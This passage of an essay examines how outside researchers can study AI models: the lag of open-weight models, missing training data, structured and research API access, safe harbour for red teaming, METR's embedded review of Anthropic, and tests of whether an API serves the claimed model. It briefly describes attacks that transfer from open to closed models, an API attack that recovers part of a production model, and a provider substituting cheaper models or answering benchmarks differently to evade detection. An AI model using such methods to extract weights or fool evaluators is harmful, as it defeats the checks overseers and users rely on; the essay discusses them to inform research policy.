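Outsiders could get round this problem if the best open-weight models were similar enough to the closed ones. On test scores they are fairly close. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from a US developer, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Laboratories may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

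The models whose internals academics study are often much further behind. Most of the open models in CSET's study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Of the 258 uses that needed weights, 49 involved GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so a laboratory may be free to download it but lack the hardware to run it.

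Some findings about behaviour have held for both open and closed models. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and the first Llama model on invented statements of the form "A is B", and neither model could then infer that B is A. The study that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards had a similar result with Llama 2. Attacks developed on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each case, the researchers could confirm the result on the closed model through an API.

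They can't do this when the finding is about a mechanism. Two models may get the same score by different means, and Lindsey's account of Mythos 5.2 suggests that even successive models from one company can differ in how much they work out silently. Finding a mechanism in an open-weight model is therefore a good reason to look for it in a closed one, but only the closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access, can look.

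### What the weights leave out

The weights are the result of training and contain no readable record of it. This matters even for a simple test score, because the questions may have leaked into the training data. Researchers with the weights can check whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to a question's exact wording, but this is only a hint. With the training data, they can search for the question itself. Studying memorisation also requires the training data, which is why Carlini and colleagues needed the Pile. Stanford HAI's signers told NTIA that some safety research needs data and checkpoints for similar reasons.

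Open data also lets outsiders find problems before anyone trains on it again. Casper and colleagues cite audits by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, which found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users of popular training datasets had overlooked. No one could have done these audits with a model's weights alone.

To establish what causes a behaviour, researchers ideally need to repeat part of the training with one thing changed. EleutherAI designed its Pythia models for this. It trained them in a range of sizes on the same public text in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints of each. In their 2023 paper on the models, Stella Biderman and colleagues resumed training from late checkpoints after replacing masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. This reduced the gender bias they measured, and because the rest of the training stayed the same, they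 could attribute the difference to the pronouns. Someone with only the finished model could fine-tune it on altered text, but couldn't rerun its original training to see what effect the original text had.

Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia among the most open models available, along with SmolLM and OLMo, a family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Other teams have also used OLMo's data and code to build new models. For *Instella*, a paper from the chipmaker AMD, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted OLMo's training code and trained a three-billion-parameter model from scratch on about four trillion tokens of public text. They report that the model beat earlier fully open models of its size and competed with leading open-weight ones.

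The recipe that Liu and colleagues published shows that some of their training data is new maths problems, which they generated from the training questions of GSM8K, a school maths test they also used to evaluate the model. This practice is common and legitimate as long as the test questions stay separate, but it helps explain a good result, and readers couldn't have learned of it from the score alone. The recipe also shows that they used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with undisclosed training data, to help write those problems. The problems make up only about 0.05% of the text in the second stage of training, but nobody outside Alibaba can trace what Qwen learned from.

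Few developers publish this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Copyright is one likely reason. Casper and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether developers may train on protected works without permission, and a company that published its data would show the owners of those works what it had used. Competition is another likely reason, since a rival could copy a good recipe. Miller and colleagues say that developers of closed models limit access to protect their intellectual property and revenue, and the same motives apply to data.

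Few universities could afford to retrain a leading model, even if every file were released. AMD used 128 of its own high-end processors for the initial training of Instella, which is a small model by current standards. Universities could still search a leading model's released data for test questions or private information.

Developers that release everything tend not to make their money by selling access to a model. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute are non-profits, and AMD sells chips that others use to train models. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

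## Can controlled access to closed models replace released weights?

A company that makes money from a model has good reason not to publish it, but it could still let outsiders do far more than type in questions. Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, named this idea in *Structured Access* (2022). He notes that a model is both information, because people can copy the file, and a tool, because they can use it without having the file. A developer can therefore let others use the model without giving them a copy.

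Shevlane thinks publishing only part of a model is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model but held back the code that produced text from it. Anyone who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, but nobody else could use the model.

Shevlane wanted scientists to still be able to study the model's internals. Under one of his proposals, a researcher would send the developer code for an interpretability analysis, and the developer would run it on the private model and return the results. Under another, approved researchers would get deeper access and promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. His shorter essay for GovAI, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggests special logins for researchers.

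One objection to controlled access is that it lets the company decide what its critics can see. Shevlane answers that governments could require a minimum level of access for researchers. He also doubts that open release shares power as widely as people assume, because each user gains the freedom to do as they like with the model but no say in how anyone else uses it. This second argument is a fair reply to someone who wants public control over AI, but a weaker reply to a scientist trying to check a company's results, who needs that freedom.

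Governments have also been slow to set rules for outside researchers' access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act did not specify minimum conditions for outside research, and that Britain and the US had only non-binding proposals. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from an event the British security think tank held in May 2026, describes access as fragmented and still largely dependent on private companies.

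### What would a research API offer?

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety papers and interviewed researchers to find out what access they needed. Prompting was often enough for testing what a model can do. But none of the papers they classed as alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend, used an API. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of which value belongs to which variable. The best open models couldn't do this reliably, and the interviewee lacked sufficient access to the models that could.

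The table compares what researchers want from an API with what APIs for closed models generally provide. Bucknall and Trager recommended every item except the one in the last row.

| Feature | Use in research | What closed APIs provide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions that outlast newer models | Repeating and comparing results | Dated snapshots, retired on the developer's schedule |
| Probabilities, and control over how the program picks tokens | Standard measures of performance, tests of robustness | Sometimes probabilities for the model's own words, rarely for words the researcher chooses |
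| Fine-tuning, with details of the procedure | Finding abilities that appear only after further training | A few set methods, at some companies |
| Families of models that differ in one respect | Tracing a behaviour to size or training | Several sizes, with little detail on how else they differ |
| Information on size, training and data | Explaining results | Partial documentation |
| Access to internals | Interpretability | Very little |

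Bucknall and Trager left model internals out of their proposed research API because internals are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. The API would not support activation patching as a result. The second reason has weakened since 2023, now that companies use interpretability in their own safety tests.

Fixed model versions should be the easiest thing for providers to supply, since they reveal nothing new about a model. But Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that met all their conditions for dependable access.

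Programmes for researchers have mostly made the ordinary service cheaper. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program have offered API credits, but these don't give researchers access to the models' activations.

Selected evaluators get more access. When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and put forward an employee for interview. It also gave METR ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. That is long enough to run a set of tests, but not to repeat them if a reviewer raises a question six months later. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

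### Why do developers offer less?

Developers restrict access to closed models to prevent theft as well as misuse. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with full access to a model's activations can work out its weights approximately "without significant difficulty", so a research API that grants such access might expose the weights it was meant to protect. Even with only ordinary output, a rival can train a cheaper model to imitate the original.

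Exposing a model's output probabilities carries a similar risk. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an API to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack did not produce a working copy of either model, but it shows that developers have a security reason to withhold probabilities that scientists want.

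Developers also have the commercial motives that Miller and colleagues describe. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason explains a particular refusal.

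Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the most sensitive access only to more trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, with an independent board deciding case by case. They admit this would limit what those researchers could publish. If researchers can't publish the training details their conclusions rely on, readers may be unable to check those conclusions, even when they are correct.

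### Running experiments on a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service led from Northeastern University, shows how remote access to internals can work. The National Science Foundation announced $9 million for it in 2024. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free programming library, and a typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python, choosing a model and a prompt and marking the points in the calculation to read or overwrite.
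2. NNsight packages these instructions and sends them to NDIF, so the researcher's own computer never has to load the model.
3. NDIF already has the model in memory. It runs the prompt and carries out the instructions as the calculation reaches each marked point. Several people can share one copy, because their changes affect only their own requests and leave the weights alone.
4. NDIF sends back the values that the researcher asked to save.

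In the Eiffel Tower experiment, those values could be just the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". This arrangement saves a lot of hardware. NDIF's 2024 pilot included the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold.

But anyone could already download Llama 3.1. The 2025 conference paper on the project, by Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, is subtitled *Democratizing Access to Open-Weight Foundation Model Internals*, and its experiments use models with public weights. NDIF helps universities that can't afford the hardware to run these models, but it doesn't let them study the internals of Claude or GPT.

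A company could run similar software on its own servers, which would come close to what Shevlane proposed in 2022. It would have to stop users from saving enough activations to reconstruct the model. It could limit how much each experiment returns or approve experiments one by one, but either measure would hinder the many interpretability researchers who look at large numbers of activations before they know what they are looking for.

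### Permission to test

Terms of service can forbid research that an API technically allows. OpenAI's terms, for example, have banned attempts to reverse engineer its models. Companies write such rules to stop rivals and criminals, but safety testers often do what a criminal would do, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. The company may close a tester's account before learning the purpose of the work. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

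In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to protect researchers in two ways. The legal protection is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. The technical protection is a promise not to suspend their accounts, which matters because legal protection is of little use to someone who has lost access to the model. Since a company can't reliably tell a tester from an attacker by the prompts alone, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or that companies offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

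Researchers also sought an exemption from US copyright law, which restricts bypassing digital locks, for research into the trustworthiness of AI. In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against it. The Office thought researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. Anthropic has run bug bounties that pay invited testers for getting past its safeguards, and in January 2026 HackerOne, which manages bug bounties for many companies, published a safe harbour statement for AI research that its customers can adopt. But a bounty covers only the faults a company has asked people to look for, so there may be no bounty that covers research on political bias or copied artwork.

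*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, and disclosure programmes that offer legal protection and cover much more than conventional security bugs. It also called for a way to send each report to every developer it might concern, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on another's. Researchers who download weights don't risk losing an account, although a licence may still restrict their work.

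### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

The main result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified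 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Nobody could have learned this from downloaded weights, because it depends on a company's records, its staff and its unreleased models. METR also had the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk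 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers of the November assessment can check much less than METR could. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny lists algorithmic progress estimates and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but couldn't describe.

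Readers can still check some of the argument. On Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Readers can judge whether "about twice" is a fair summary of those numbers, but they can't rerun the benchmarks on Anthropic's internal models, which matter a great deal to the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that scores jumped once and the pace otherwise didn't change.

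Readers are even less able to check METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They also cannot learn how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, because the company dropped a planned check before METR reached a conclusion. METR could compare the company's claims with internal evidence, which Anthropic supplied, but everyone else has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

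There are reasons to give METR that trust. It took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, writing in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But Bot Mutiny says METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

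Controlled access doesn't always involve such heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the exceptions METR noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Terms vary between projects, however. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

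Confidential sharing could let more people check the November findings without helping Anthropic's competitors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined on 4 December. In his reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

### Is the API serving the right model?

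People who use a model remotely also have to trust that the provider is running the model it claims to run. Outsiders can test this by sending the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examined how a dishonest provider could escape detection. It could use a compressed copy whose text closely resembles the original's, send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise a well-known benchmark and use the real model to answer it. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its output catches more of these substitutions, but many APIs don't return them. Outsiders also have no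 trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the API's answers with its earlier ones, or a reseller's answers with the developer's.

Cryptography may offer a better check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced each response. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve is still a prototype, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the extra computation at 70 to 95 times the normal amount. That would be far too much for everyday chat, but perhaps acceptable for a few hundred test questions in a paper. If a developer kept the same commitment for a snapshot,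 readers could confirm that the weights hadn't changed, but they still couldn't tell whether the model had seen the questions in training.

### Access that ends and weights that stay public

For a scientist, the most serious weakness of controlled access is that whoever grants it can end it or choose who gets it, as OpenAI did with Codex. Even without hostile intent, a company can do harm by admitting only people it already knows, because a mistake they all share may go unnoticed and a sceptic from elsewhere can't repeat the work. A law guaranteeing access, or an independent board to decide on applications, would reduce the problem but wouldn't give researchers the security of having their own copy.

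Supporters of controlled access can reply that nobody can recall published weights if the release turns out badly, and that the strongest models may never be published at all. The second point is harder for advocates of open weights to answer. Raschka measured the 93-day lag by comparing open models with closed ones already on sale, while METR's estimate depended partly on models that were not on sale. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post about outside safety research, warns that the gap between the models available to laboratory staff and those available to outsiders may grow. If a dangerous behaviour first appears in an unreleased model, outside scientists can study it only if the company gives them access.

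Permanent release is less risky for an old model than for a new one if newer open models already make the same harms possible. A developer could therefore offer controlled access to its latest model and publish the weights when it retires the model. xAI released the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, after it had launched Grok 4. Researchers who had tested Grok 2 through an API could then repeat at least the parts of their work that depended only on the model.
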